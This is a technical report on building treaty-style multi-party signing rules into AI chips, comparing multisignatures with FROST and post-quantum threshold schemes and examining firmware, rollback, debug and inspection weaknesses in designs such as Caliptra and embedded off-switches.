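The chip must ignore repeated signers because otherwise one signer could attach its own signature five times and satisfy a five-of-seven rule alone. In this code, the set already prevents that because adding a name twice doesn't make the set larger, so step 4 only saves the chip some work. If an engineer replaced the set with a simple counter, step 4 would be necessary for security. Discarding identical signatures would not be enough, because many signature algorithms use fresh randomness each time, which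 lets one signer make any number of different valid signatures on the same order.

The code adds a signer's name to the set only after verifying the signature. If it added the name before checking, a saboteur could list junk signatures under the real signers' names before the genuine ones, which the chip would then skip.

The code tells signers apart by name, so if the table lists the same public key under two names, whoever holds that key counts as two signers. The people who install the table have to make sure all the keys differ. They should also limit the length of the signature list, or an attacker could keep the chip busy checking a million invalid signatures.

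### Splitting one key among several signers

Threshold signatures build on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 for dividing a secret. The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose three signers are to share the secret 42 so that any two can recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. A dealer picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line

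*f*(*x*) = 42 + 7*x*.

The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. Signer 1 gets *f*(1) = 49, signer 2 gets *f*(2) = 56 and signer 3 gets *f*(3) = 63.

Signers 1 and 3 can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by suitable weights and adding the results. The weight for signer *i* is the product, over every other participating signer *j*, of

*j* / (*j* − *i*).

Signer 1's weight is therefore 3/2 and signer 3's is −1/2, so the weighted sum is (3 × 49 − 63) / 2 = 42. Modulo 97, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights become 50 and 48, and the weighted sum becomes 50 × 49 + 48 × 63 = 5,474 = 56 × 97 + 42, which again leaves 42.

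Signer 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share 49 alone. If the secret were 10, a slope of 39 would give the same share, and every other possible secret also has exactly one slope that fits. For a threshold of *k*, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 instead of a line, so a five-of-seven scheme uses a polynomial of degree four and seven points on it. Real keys use a modulus of about 76 digits.

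Shamir's method is not enough by itself for activation orders. If five signers pooled their shares to rebuild the key, whoever did the calculation would have it and could sign anything from then on. The signers need a way to use the key without rebuilding it.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

FROST is the best-specified protocol for doing this. RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), describes it. An internet research group on cryptography reached consensus on the text, but it is not a formal internet standard.

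FROST produces Schnorr signatures, the family to which the widely used Ed25519 algorithm belongs. They rely on points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together. Given a fixed public point *B*, anyone can compute *sB*, which is *B* added to itself *s* times, but nobody can feasibly work back from *sB* to *s*. The private key is *s* and the public key is *PK* = *sB*. To sign a message *m*, a single signer picks a random one-time number *r*, called a nonce, and computes

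*R* = *rB*, *c* = *H*(*R*, *PK*, *m*), *z* = *r* + *cs*.

The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*). A chip accepts it if *zB* = *R* + *c* × *PK*, which works because both sides equal (*r* + *cs*)*B*. The private key appears only in the formula for *z*, where the signer multiplies it by a public number and adds the nonce. Several signers can each compute part of *z* and add up the parts.

In round one of FROST, each participating signer *i* chooses two secret nonces, *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*, and sends the points *Dᵢ* = *dᵢB* and *Eᵢ* = *eᵢB* to a coordinator. The coordinator sends everyone the order and the full list of points.

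In round two, each signer computes a "binding factor" *ρᵢ* for every participant, by hashing the public key, the order, the list of points and the participant's number. The signers can then all work out the same *R*, by adding up *Dᵢ* + *ρᵢEᵢ* for all participants, and the same *c*. Each returns

*zᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *ρᵢeᵢ* + *cλᵢsᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is the signer's key share and *λᵢ* is its Shamir weight. The coordinator adds these up to get *z*.

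The small example shows why this works. Signer 1's weighted share is 50 × 49, or 25 modulo 97, and signer 3's is 48 × 63, or 17. These add up to 42. Suppose the signers' combined nonces, *dᵢ* + *ρᵢeᵢ*, are 20 and 30, and *c* is 5. Signer 1 returns 20 + 5 × 25 = 145, or 48 modulo 97. Signer 3 returns 30 + 5 × 17 = 115, or 18. The coordinator adds 48 and 18 to get 66. A single signer with the key 42 and the nonce 50 would get the same result, because 50 + 5 × 42 = 260, or 66 modulo 97. Nobody computed the key 42 during signing, and the nonces hid the weighted shares from the coordinator.

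A signer loses that protection if it uses a nonce twice. If signer 1 used the nonce 20 again with *c* = 6, it would return 73, and subtracting its earlier response, 48, would reveal its weighted share, 25. Connolly and colleagues therefore require fresh randomness for every signature. Ordinary Ed25519 calculates its nonces from the key and the message, but doing that in FROST would let an attacker recover the key. The binding factors protect against a different attack, in which someone runs many signing sessions at once and combines parts of them into a signature on a message that the honest signers never approved.

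The coordinator can stall the signing or leave a signer out, but cannot forge a signature. An ordinary Ed25519 checking circuit accepts FROST signatures, so the chip needs no special circuitry for them.

### How the two schemes differ in use

A multisignature shows who approved an order. Anyone with the public keys can check that, for example, France and Japan signed, which would help a chip owner challenge the order in court. Proving that a signer did not sign is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take evidence from every device that contains the signer's private key. A FROST signature, by contrast, looks the same whichever five signers made it. The coordinator knows who took part, but others would have to trust its records. Some signers, such as a small state that fears retaliation, may prefer a signature that doesn't identify them. *Pebble* (Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues,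 2026) presents a threshold scheme whose signatures can commit to extra data without changing format, and the data could include proof of which signers took part.

With a threshold signature, a signer can be replaced without updating the chips. The current signers can run a protocol that gives a new group fresh shares of the same private key, so the public key stays the same. With a multisignature, every chip has to receive a new list of public keys, approved under the existing signing rule.

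But the old shares still work after new ones are issued. Five former holders who kept theirs could keep signing orders that the chips would accept. If signing takes five of seven shares, at least three of the seven holders would have to delete their old shares before the rest became useless. Any five holders could also quietly lower the threshold by issuing new shares that let two people sign, without any change to the chip. A foreign buyer who took a chip apart would find one public key, which looks the same whether seven governments share the private key or one company holds it. With a multisignature, the buyer could find seven public keys and a rule that requires signatures from five of them. The buyer would still have to find out who controls the keys, but the chip would enforce the five-key rule.

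Multisignatures also make it easier to create the keys, because each signer generates a key pair alone and hands over the public half. With threshold signatures, somebody has to create the shares. The FROST specification by Connolly and colleagues leaves this step out, except for an appendix in which a trusted dealer generates the key and divides it. A dealer would be a poor choice for a treaty, since it sees the whole key. The alternative is distributed key generation. Each signer picks a secret number, splits it by Shamir's method and sends one share to each of the others. Each signer then adds up the shares it has received. The private key is the sum of all the secret numbers, but nobody calculates that sum. The drawback is that all the signers have to take part in one joint procedure and trust the software that runs it.

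Compound rules are also easier to implement with multisignatures. Once the chip has verified the signatures, it needs only a few lines of logic to check that the signers include the manufacturer, the regulator and any three of five treaty members. A threshold scheme can enforce the same rule with weighted votes, by giving each signer as many key shares as it has votes. However, each threshold needs its own key. If activation takes five signers and a change of settings takes three, a threshold scheme needs two keys, and each signer must hold shares of both. A multisignature chip can use the same seven public keys for both actions and require a different number of signatures for each.

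Multisignatures need little extra storage or circuitry. An Ed25519 public key takes 32 bytes and a signature takes 64, so seven keys and five signatures come to 544 bytes, compared with 96 for one of each. The chip can check all five signatures in turn with a single circuit.

The two methods also combine well. For example, a bloc of small states that acts as one approver can share a single key among its members. The chip would list the bloc's public key next to those of the major powers, and the bloc could admit a new member without anyone having to update the chip.

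### Activation orders and licence circuits

A plausible rule of thumb is to use separate signatures for activation orders, which are rare, and one threshold signature for operating licences that small circuits check all over a chip. The advice on activation orders is sound. A guarantee processor can check five signatures in a fraction of a second, and the order might arrive once in the chip's life. Separate signatures also make each signer's approval visible, keep key generation simple and let the chip enforce the threshold.

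It is a weak argument that a small circuit has no room for several keys, though this is the usual reason for the advice on licences. The security blocks in James Petrie's design consist mostly of a circuit for checking one ECDSA signature (an older elliptic-curve type), and a block could reuse that circuit to check several. It would also have to store more public keys, but seven uncompressed keys take up only 3,584 bits, against 512 for one, and permanent memory needs roughly one transistor per bit. With some extra control logic, a block of 40,000 transistors might grow by a tenth. The chip has room for this because the blocks take up so little of it.

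A better reason to use a single shared key is that the blocks are permanent. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building the public keys into the circuit, to reduce the risk that somebody misconfigures them after manufacture. A list of seven signers built in this way could never change. With a single shared key, governments could join or leave by redistributing shares, without any change to the blocks. The conclusion therefore seems right for Petrie's blocks, but because signers can be replaced rather than because of size. It doesn't extend to the licences described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which firmware checks when the chip starts or uses up its allowance. The regulator's public key is part of that firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update, and separate signatures would work just as well.

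Threshold signing also does not reduce the signers' workload. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence for that number, so that no one can reuse old licences. For one of its estimates, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not review that many, so the key shares would have to be on servers that sign automatically and continuously, where they would be easier to steal.

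Batching could solve this. The signers could arrange a billion random numbers in a hash tree, which reduces them to one hash, and sign only that hash. Each block would receive the signature and the 30 intermediate hashes that link its number to the signed hash, about a kilobyte of data. Officials would then need to approve only a few signatures a day. However, a block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that restarted would have to wait for the next batch.

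If all signers must approve, the manufacturer could avoid both methods by building a different signer's public key into each group of blocks. With three signers, each signer's licence would unlock a third of the blocks. A chip is useless when a third of its blocks don't work, so all three signers would have to approve. This needs no extra circuitry or joint signing, but it can't provide a k-of-n rule.

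### Quantum-resistant signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate private keys from public keys for ECDSA and Ed25519, and therefore for FROST, which would let its owner forge every signer's approval. Nobody has built one yet, but a chip sold in 2028 might still be in use in the late 2030s, and a dormant feature may not be activated for years. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for this reason, and add that AI may speed up progress in quantum computing.

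The main replacement is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2024 as FIPS 204. Its security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The middle of its three security levels, ML-DSA-65, has signatures of 3,309 bytes and public keys of 1,952 bytes. An activation order with four signatures would carry

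4 × 3,309 = 13,236 bytes,

or about 13 kilobytes, compared with 256 bytes for four Ed25519 signatures. For a file that a chip receives once in several years, this hardly matters. It matters more for licences, since 1,000 blocks with one signature each would need 3.3 megabytes every time.

Making a threshold version of ML-DSA is hard. As in a Schnorr signature, the signer computes *z* = *y* + *cs*, where *y* is a random nonce, but here *z*, *y* and *cs* are long lists of small numbers, and the checker accepts *z* only if all its numbers are small. In FROST, the arithmetic wraps around the modulus, so every value of *z* is equally likely and reveals nothing about the secret. The small numbers in ML-DSA don't wrap around, so *z* can leak information. Suppose one entry of *y* is a random whole number from −100 to 100 and the matching entry of *cs* is 3. Then that entry of *z* ranges from −97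 to 103, and anyone who sees a 103 learns that the entry of *cs* was positive. If entries of *cs* always lie between −3 and 3, the signer can prevent the leak with a rejection step, which discards any *z* with an entry outside −97 to 97 and starts again with a new *y*. Every remaining value is equally likely whatever the secret. With ML-DSA's actual parameters, an ordinary signer succeeds on roughly one attempt in four or five.

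With several signers, this causes three problems. First, the signers must check whether *z* is acceptable without revealing a rejected *z*, because that would leak information about the key. Second, if each signer applies the step to its own part, an attempt succeeds only when all of them pass, so five signers with a one-in-four chance each would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Third, Shamir's weights tend to be large. In the example above they were 50 and 48 out of a possible 96. Multiplying a small share by a weight like that produces a number that is no longer small.

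### What the 2026 schemes achieve

Mithril, a scheme from *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026), solves these problems for small groups. It avoids Shamir's weights by making the private key a plain sum of many short secrets. If any two of three signers can sign, there is one secret for each pair, known to both. Signer 1 lacks the secret that belongs to signers 2 and 3, so it can't sign alone, but any two signers know all three secrets between them. Requiring five of seven signers would take 35 secrets, and each signer would hold 15. These numbers grow quickly with group size, which is one reason the scheme suits only small groups.

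Mithril's signers also draw their nonces from a ball rather than a cube, which makes it more likely that everyone passes the rejection step. In their NIST talk on *Mithril*, del Pino, Celi and colleagues (2026) reported that each attempt takes three rounds of messages, with parameters that aim for a success rate of one half. At that rate, at least one of ten parallel attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. The signers can create the key jointly in four rounds. The scheme is efficient with up to six signers, so a five-of-seven rule is just outside its range. Each signer sends less than a megabyte on average, and signing takes under a second even across continents. Pebble, from Kondi and colleagues, takes a similar approach with a simpler security proof but needs up to 35% more communication.

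Larger groups can use *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for up to about 64 signers. The signers carry out the rejection step together on hidden values. Quorus assumes that a majority of signers are honest, which is a serious limitation for treaties. A five-of-seven rule should be safe even if four signers collude, but four of seven is a majority, so their collusion would break this assumption.

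Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, count 16 to 29 rounds for each Quorus signature. Their own scheme, also called TALUS, takes one or two rounds for any number of signers, but two versions of it have been broken. In July 2026, Niot (2026), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS*, showed that an outsider could work out the signers' shares just by watching the key-generation messages. In August, Jo (2026), in *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4*, broke a later version by getting two groups of signers to use the same nonce and subtracting the results, much as in the FROST example above. The current version requires a new key after about 16,000 signatures. That would be more than enough for activation orders, but Petrie's security blocks would reach the limit in less than a second.

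Other designers give up compatibility with ML-DSA. Kao (2026), in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, lists two such schemes. Ringtail signs in two rounds and produces 13-kilobyte signatures, while the other scheme's signatures are 17 kilobytes.

| Method | Rounds | Signers | Size | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ML-DSA-65 signatures | One message from each signer | Any number | 3.3 KB each | Size grows with the threshold |
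| Mithril | 3 per attempt | Up to 6 | 3.3 KB | Small groups only |
| Quorus | 16–29 | Up to about 64 | 3.3 KB | Needs an honest majority |
| TALUS | 1 or 2 | Any number | 3.3 KB | Needs trusted hardware or an honest majority, and frequent new keys |
| Ringtail | 2 | Any number | 13 KB | Standard ML-DSA checkers reject it |

Four separate ML-DSA-65 signatures take up about as much space as one Ringtail signature, and they need no new cryptography. Separate signing also suits how governments handle important keys, because each signer can take its key out of the safe on any day it chooses, sign once and put it back. A protocol with 20 rounds would need all the signing devices to exchange messages repeatedly, which is awkward if their owners keep them off networks. There is little reason to use threshold ML-DSA for activation orders, since it is complex and immature.

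### Hash-based signatures

Hash-based signatures are a more conservative quantum-resistant option because their security depends only on the hash function, which the chip needs anyway, rather than on newer lattice problems. NIST has standardised a stateless type, SLH-DSA, in FIPS 205 and stateful types in SP 800-208. The US National Security Agency recommends the stateful types for signing firmware.

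A stateful key contains a fixed supply of one-time keys, and the signer must keep track of which ones it has used, since using one twice can allow forgery. This suits a manufacturer that signs a few dozen updates and keeps careful records, but a signing device restored from an old backup could reuse keys. SLH-DSA avoids this problem, though its signatures are larger, at 7,856 bytes or more. NIST has proposed versions with smaller signatures for keys that will sign only a limited number of messages, which would suit activation orders well. Members of NIST's pqc-forum mailing list were discussing comments on the draft in June 2026.

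Hash-based schemes have little of the algebraic structure that lets signers add up partial results, so efficient threshold versions are hard to build. This is another reason to favour separate signatures, which work with any algorithm.

### NIST's threshold call

No official standard for threshold signatures in ML-DSA exists yet, and one is unlikely soon. In January 2026 NIST asked cryptographers to submit threshold schemes, aiming to build a public body of reference material. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, divide the submissions into Class N, for threshold versions of algorithms that NIST has already specified, and Class S, for others. Brandão (2026), in *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, stresses that the call is not a competition to select a standard.

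Teams first submit a short preview and give a talk. NIST (2026) lists 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended on 13 October. They include FROST, Mithril, Quorus, TALUS and a threshold version of hash-based signatures called Haystack. The Mithril and TALUS teams have declared that patents may apply, which could complicate an open-source chip design. Teams then submit full packages with specifications, code and test results. In Brandão's January schedule, these were due on 19 October 2026 and a NIST report would follow around 2027, but as of November NIST had not confirmed new deadlines. The report may recommend further steps, so a standard probably won't be ready until after 2027.

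Any signature from a Class N signing scheme must pass the ordinary check for the algorithm it is based on. A chip with a standard ML-DSA checker and a table of public keys can therefore accept separate signatures now, and later accept a threshold signature as the approval of one listed signer.

### HAWK and the risk of choosing one algorithm

A checking algorithm built into silicon stays there for the life of the chip. Expert opinion of an algorithm can change quickly, as it did in 2026 with a signature scheme called HAWK. Its main attraction was its small quantum-resistant signatures (555 bytes at the lower of its two security levels), which would have suited a designer short of space. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK was still in contention to become an additional signature standard.

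On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK found by the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that experts had missed in two years of review. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000, supervised by a person who was not a lattice specialist. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for code-breakers, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it is expected to take three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, because doubling its key size to restore the lost security would have made it uncompetitive.

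The versions meant for real use are still far beyond any computer's ability to break, although the estimated work needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. Attackers could not have immediately forged approvals for a chip that relied on it. But the chip's makers would have been left with an abandoned algorithm, a much smaller safety margin and no way to change the circuit, at a time when AI was making such discoveries easier. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and then published it. A government that found a similar attack on an algorithm in its rivals' chips might well keep it secret and use it to forge approvals.

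The attack is specific to HAWK and doesn't affect ML-DSA, which has had much more scrutiny. However, according to *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein showed that certain bugs in ML-DSA software let an attacker recover the private key almost instantly. He estimates that a quarter of ML-DSA software libraries will have severe vulnerabilities when first released, and argues for pairing ML-DSA with Ed25519. Each signer would then sign every order with both algorithms, and the chip would require both signatures, so a forger would have to defeat both algorithms. The Ed25519 signature would add only 64 bytes per signer. If the chip accepted either signature alone, it would be only as secure as the weaker algorithm.

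Designers could also put the checking code in firmware, so that the signers could replace a weakened algorithm. Something permanent still has to authenticate the replacement, and a hash-based signature seems the safest choice for this. For circuits that nobody can update, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends using different algorithms in different blocks of the same chip, including some that are quantum-resistant and, ideally, some that use no cryptography.

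Separate signatures also let signers use different algorithms, which protects against a break in one of them. If five of the seven signers must approve, the treaty could allow at most four to use the same algorithm, for example four with ML-DSA and three with SLH-DSA. Someone who broke ML-DSA completely could then forge four approvals but would still need a real one from an SLH-DSA signer.

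## Building the signing rule into the chip

To apply a five-of-seven rule, a chip has to contain seven public keys, the number five and the logic that checks signatures against them. None of this is secret, but anyone who can alter it can activate the feature without the signers' consent. The rule therefore protects chip owners only if no other route, such as the manufacturer's ordinary firmware update, a debugging connection or a recovery mode, can switch the feature on or replace the check.

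### Where to store the keys and the rule

The most permanent place to store the signers' public keys is mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the chip's circuit pattern. Factories project this pattern onto silicon through plates called masks, so every chip made from the same masks contains the same keys, and nobody can change them afterwards. To replace a signer, the manufacturer would have to make a new mask, and only chips made with that mask would contain the new signer's key. The keys must also exist before production starts, which may be years before a treaty.

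One-time fuses are more flexible. Each fuse starts as a zero, and a pulse of current permanently turns it into a one. A manufacturer can burn different keys into different batches after fabrication, and can leave some fuses blank for later. Because fuses take up space, burning in only a hash of the key list makes sense. Seven ML-DSA-65 public keys take 13,664 bytes, while a 384-bit hash of them takes 48 bytes. The activation order would carry the full list, and the chip would hash that list and compare the result with the hash in its fuses before checking any signatures.

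If the fuses hold only a fixed hash, the signers can revoke a key but can't replace it. Suppose each of the seven keys has a fuse that marks it as revoked. After one revocation, five of the remaining six signers must approve an order, so two can block it instead of three. After two revocations, every remaining signer has a veto, and after three, no order can pass.

A list of signers stored in ordinary rewritable memory can be replaced entirely, as long as the chip accepts a new list only with the existing signers' approval. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, uses a similar signed file when a chip changes owners. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the company that created the chip or the current owner can endorse the new owner's keys. A treaty scheme would have to remove the company's power to do this, because otherwise the company could install new signers on its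 own.

The chip also needs protection against old signer lists. A version number in fuses would stop someone from restoring list 1 after list 2 had replaced it, but five signers from list 1 could still sign a rival list 2 later and continue from there to any version number. The chip must therefore record which list it accepted, for example by burning that list's hash into fuses. Each hash takes 384 bits, so ten amendments would use 3,840 fuses. Even then, a chip stored in a warehouse since before the first amendment will accept whichever list 2 reaches it first. If list 1 named a single government, that government would keep sole power over every chip that had not yet received the amendment.

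The signing rule is best split across several kinds of storage. A small permanent program in mask ROM can count signatures, a hash in fuses can fix the first list of signers, and later lists can arrive as signed files. This is close to existing practice. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, requires secure boot to begin from something immutable, such as mask ROM, and to allow keys to be revoked or rotated.

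### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, already requires two parties to sign its firmware. The manufacturer's signature vouches that the firmware is genuine. The owner's signature, typically a cloud company's, confirms that the owner wants to run it. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is now at revision 2.1, and its contributors work for AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The firmware file contains both parties' public keys and signatures, and a permanent program in the chip checks them as follows:

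1. Hash the manufacturer's list of keys, compare the result with the hash in the fuses, and confirm that the keys in use are on the list.
2. Hash the owner's keys and, if the fuses contain an owner's hash, compare the two.
3. Confirm that nobody has revoked the manufacturer's keys.
4. Check the manufacturer's signatures and then the owner's.
5. Confirm that the firmware matches the hashes that both parties signed.
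6. Compare the firmware's security version with the minimum in the fuses.

Each party signs with both ECDSA and a quantum-resistant algorithm, which is either ML-DSA-87 or a hash-based type called LMS.

The condition in step 2 is important because, if the owner's fuses are blank, the chip accepts whichever owner keys the file contains. The manufacturer could then generate owner keys itself and supply both parties' signatures. An inspector could notice, since the chip's attestation reports cover the owner's keys, but the firmware would still run. Once the fuses contain the owner's hash, Caliptra enforces a two-of-two rule, and either party can block an update.

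How much firmware Caliptra controls also depends on how the manufacturer integrates it. In passive mode, it controls only its own firmware. It records and reports hashes of the chip's other firmware, but relies on the rest of the chip to block any of it. In subsystem mode, it authorises the other firmware too. A dormant feature would need subsystem mode or an equivalent, since otherwise the manufacturer could change the feature's behaviour through firmware that Caliptra only records.

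The file format holds signatures from one manufacturer and one owner. A group of treaty members could take the owner's place with a threshold key, so that firmware would need approval from the manufacturer and, say, any five of seven states. But they would need threshold versions of both ECDSA and ML-DSA-87, and the cloud company that bought the chip would lose its power to approve firmware. Storing more keys and counting separate signatures would be cryptographically simpler, but the result would no longer be standard Caliptra, which CHIPS Alliance intends manufacturers to adopt without modification.

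### Ordinary firmware updates

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* lists services that every root of trust has to provide, including firmware updates, key revocation, rollback protection, debug unlocking and ownership transfer. Signers could use the list to look for bypasses, since each service affects what the chip runs or whose signature it accepts.

The manufacturer's own updates are the most direct way around the signing rule. With the firmware-based licences in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, for example, the manufacturer could sign a version that has no licence check. Similarly, OpenTitan's boot process, as described by Google's open-source hardware project Open Se Cura, has a stage called ROM_EXT that checks the owner's signature on the next stage. The company that created the chip can update ROM_EXT with its own signature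 alone, so it could issue a version that skips the owner's check. Letting the manufacturer sign updates alone is reasonable in an ordinary product, whose buyers rely on the manufacturer anyway, but it would defeat a treaty scheme.

The signature check must run in permanent code, or in firmware that can change only under the same multi-party rule. The hardware must also prevent other firmware from activating the feature. For example, if the guarantee processor turns on metering by writing a one to a register, and the power-management processor can also write to that register, the manufacturer can activate metering with a power-management update. Caliptra uses wiring to solve a similar problem. It loads firmware for a neighbouring control processor into a region of memory that the processor cannot reach until Caliptra has authorised the contents.

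### Old firmware

Firmware signatures normally stay valid, so someone could reinstall genuine firmware from before a bug fix, or from before the multi-party rule existed. To prevent this, designers give each release a security version number and store the lowest acceptable number in fuses in the chip. The chip rejects firmware with a lower number, even if its signatures are valid.

CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* explains how Caliptra and the control processor beside it enforce a minimum firmware version. The minimum equals the number of fuses burned in a row, so raising it from 7 to 8 means burning one more. Nobody can unburn a fuse, and neither a power cut during burning nor a sale to a new owner lowers the minimum. A release can be version 10 but set the minimum at 7, which lets owners go back to versions 7 to 9 if the new one causes trouble.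 Only the permanent boot program burns these fuses, and only when signed firmware calls for it, so an attacker who takes over the running software can't raise the minimum.

The method has some gaps:

- With 32 fuses the minimum can't go above 32. After that, the chip can no longer exclude a version that turns out to be faulty.
- A mistaken increase is permanent.
- One fuse disables the whole protection. It exists for development work, and CHIPS Alliance warns manufacturers never to set it on production devices. A treaty chip would do better to leave it out.
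- The minimum rises only on chips that install the update. If version 8 has a bug and version 9 fixes it, the owner of a chip that is still on version 7 can install version 8 and exploit the bug indefinitely.

*Near-Term Enforcement* recommends that chips attest to their minimum firmware version, so that a regulator can find the ones that have fallen behind. Raising the minimum can force owners to give up firmware they prefer, so it should require as many signatures as a patch does.

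### Debug access and recovery

Engineers diagnose faulty chips through a debug port, which lets them stop the processor and change its registers. Before Caliptra's debug port opens, the hardware erases the chip's secrets, and the port closes only after a full restart. Without those secrets, the chip can't sign genuine attestation reports, so an owner can't use the port to fake low meter readings. But erasing secrets wouldn't stop someone from setting a register that throttles the chip. Designers could keep the AI circuits off while the port is open. Neither side would then gain much from using the port, but engineers could no longer test a faulty chip under load.

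Unfinished chips are another risk. While a chip is in its "unprovisioned" state, its fuses are still blank, and Caliptra doesn't check the manufacturer's keys against them. A chip that left the factory in this state would accept firmware signed with anybody's keys.

Recovery modes exist because a chip with corrupted firmware can't repair itself. In Caliptra's recovery mode, another component on the circuit board sends a fresh copy, and the permanent program checks its signatures as it would for any other firmware. Signers should reject a design whose emergency firmware needs only the manufacturer's signature. Building the emergency firmware permanently into the chip would avoid the question of who signs it, but a vulnerability in it would be impossible to patch without the users' cooperation, as Petrie and Aarne point out about fallback versions in general.

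No signing rule can secure a chip against someone who attacks the circuit itself. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who apply a voltage pulse just as the chip checks a signature, making the check wrongly pass. CHIPS Alliance puts attacks that open the chip's package outside Caliptra's scope. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the problem is worse in governance than in ordinary security because the attacker may be the chip's own user.

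### The embedded off-switch

The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* removes the attack paths through firmware by checking licences without it. The design uses thousands of security blocks, each a small fixed circuit with the public key in mask ROM. Each block generates a new random number, or nonce, and increases its usage allowance only when the owner returns a signed licence for that nonce. The logic that stops working when the allowance runs out can be as simple as a switch that sends data left or right based on the first bit of its address.

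The nonces are 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one would be about 10⁻²⁵. The circuits that collect nonces and deliver licences need little protection, because tampering with them can't produce a valid signature. To use a chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

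One danger is a route through the chip that no block controls, so Petrie wants auditors to check the layout for such routes. Because a flaw in the block's design would also repeat thousands of times, he recommends putting several independently designed types of block on each chip.

In the published design, the blocks need a licence from the first time the chip powers on. To sell chips with this requirement switched off, the manufacturer could add a one-time fuse to each block, which the block would burn after verifying an activation order. But burning a fuse takes a high-voltage supply from outside the block, and Petrie notes in another context that an attacker may be able to disable this supply, which would let an owner prevent activation. Alternatively, the signers could license every chip freely until a treaty took effect, but buyers would then depend on those licences from the day of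 purchase.

Petrie leaves multi-party licences to future work, and O'Gara and colleagues list them among open research questions. To check several signatures, each block would have to track which signers had approved the current nonce. Under a five-of-seven rule, this would take seven bits, one per signer. The block would increase the allowance once, when the fifth valid signature arrived, and clear the bits whenever it generated a new nonce. If it failed to clear them, old approvals would count towards every later licence. A threshold signature would avoid this tracking, because the block would check only one signature.

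Petrie would include some blocks that use no public-key cryptography, in case somebody breaks the public-key algorithms. In one version, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals the 50 that the nonce selects. Such a block can't enforce a minimum number of signers, because anyone who has the secret bits can license it alone, and a signer who lacks them plays no part in licensing it. As long as the public-key algorithms remain unbroken, the other blocks would still enforce the five-of-seven rule, because the chip doesn't work unless all its blocks do. If the algorithms were broken, an attacker would need help from only one party that held the secret bits.

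### Inspecting the design and the chips

Signers who distrust the manufacturer will want to check the chip's design themselves. Publishing it lets their engineers search for hidden ways around the signing rule. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising examples of published designs, and argue that commercial designers are usually too rushed to test security thoroughly.

A flaw can be hard to see even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest having rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another. Caliptra might not satisfy the Chinese government in its current form, because each of its listed contributors works for one of four American companies.

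Outside reviewers can help, but they usually examine the design rather than the product. When the security firm NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, its goals included testing the defences against induced faults and checking whether measurements could be lost without detection. Even a good result would not show that the factory built the reviewed design. Caliptra's specification also excludes the physical countermeasures and the factory's own circuit components, and the AI chip around Caliptra may be entirely closed.

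To compare the product with the design, inspectors can take finished chips apart and photograph the circuits. If they sample a fraction *p* of all chips, and *n* chips have been altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one device in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one altered chip is about 10% if 100 chips have been altered, about 63% if 1,000 have, and about 95% if 3,000 have. They mistakenly describe the formula for this probability as the chance of sampling none.

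Sampling works well against the signers' main worry, because a government that wanted a secret way to activate metering everywhere would need to alter most of the chips, and almost any sample would include one. But someone who wanted to free only a hundred chips from the rules would probably escape detection. The larger uncertainty is whether inspectors would recognise an altered chip. Aarne and Petrie give no figure for how often imaging would reveal a small deliberate change among billions of transistors. If imaging revealed it half the time, the 63% chance would fall to 39%. They also suggest imaging only part of the sample to save money, which would lower the odds further.

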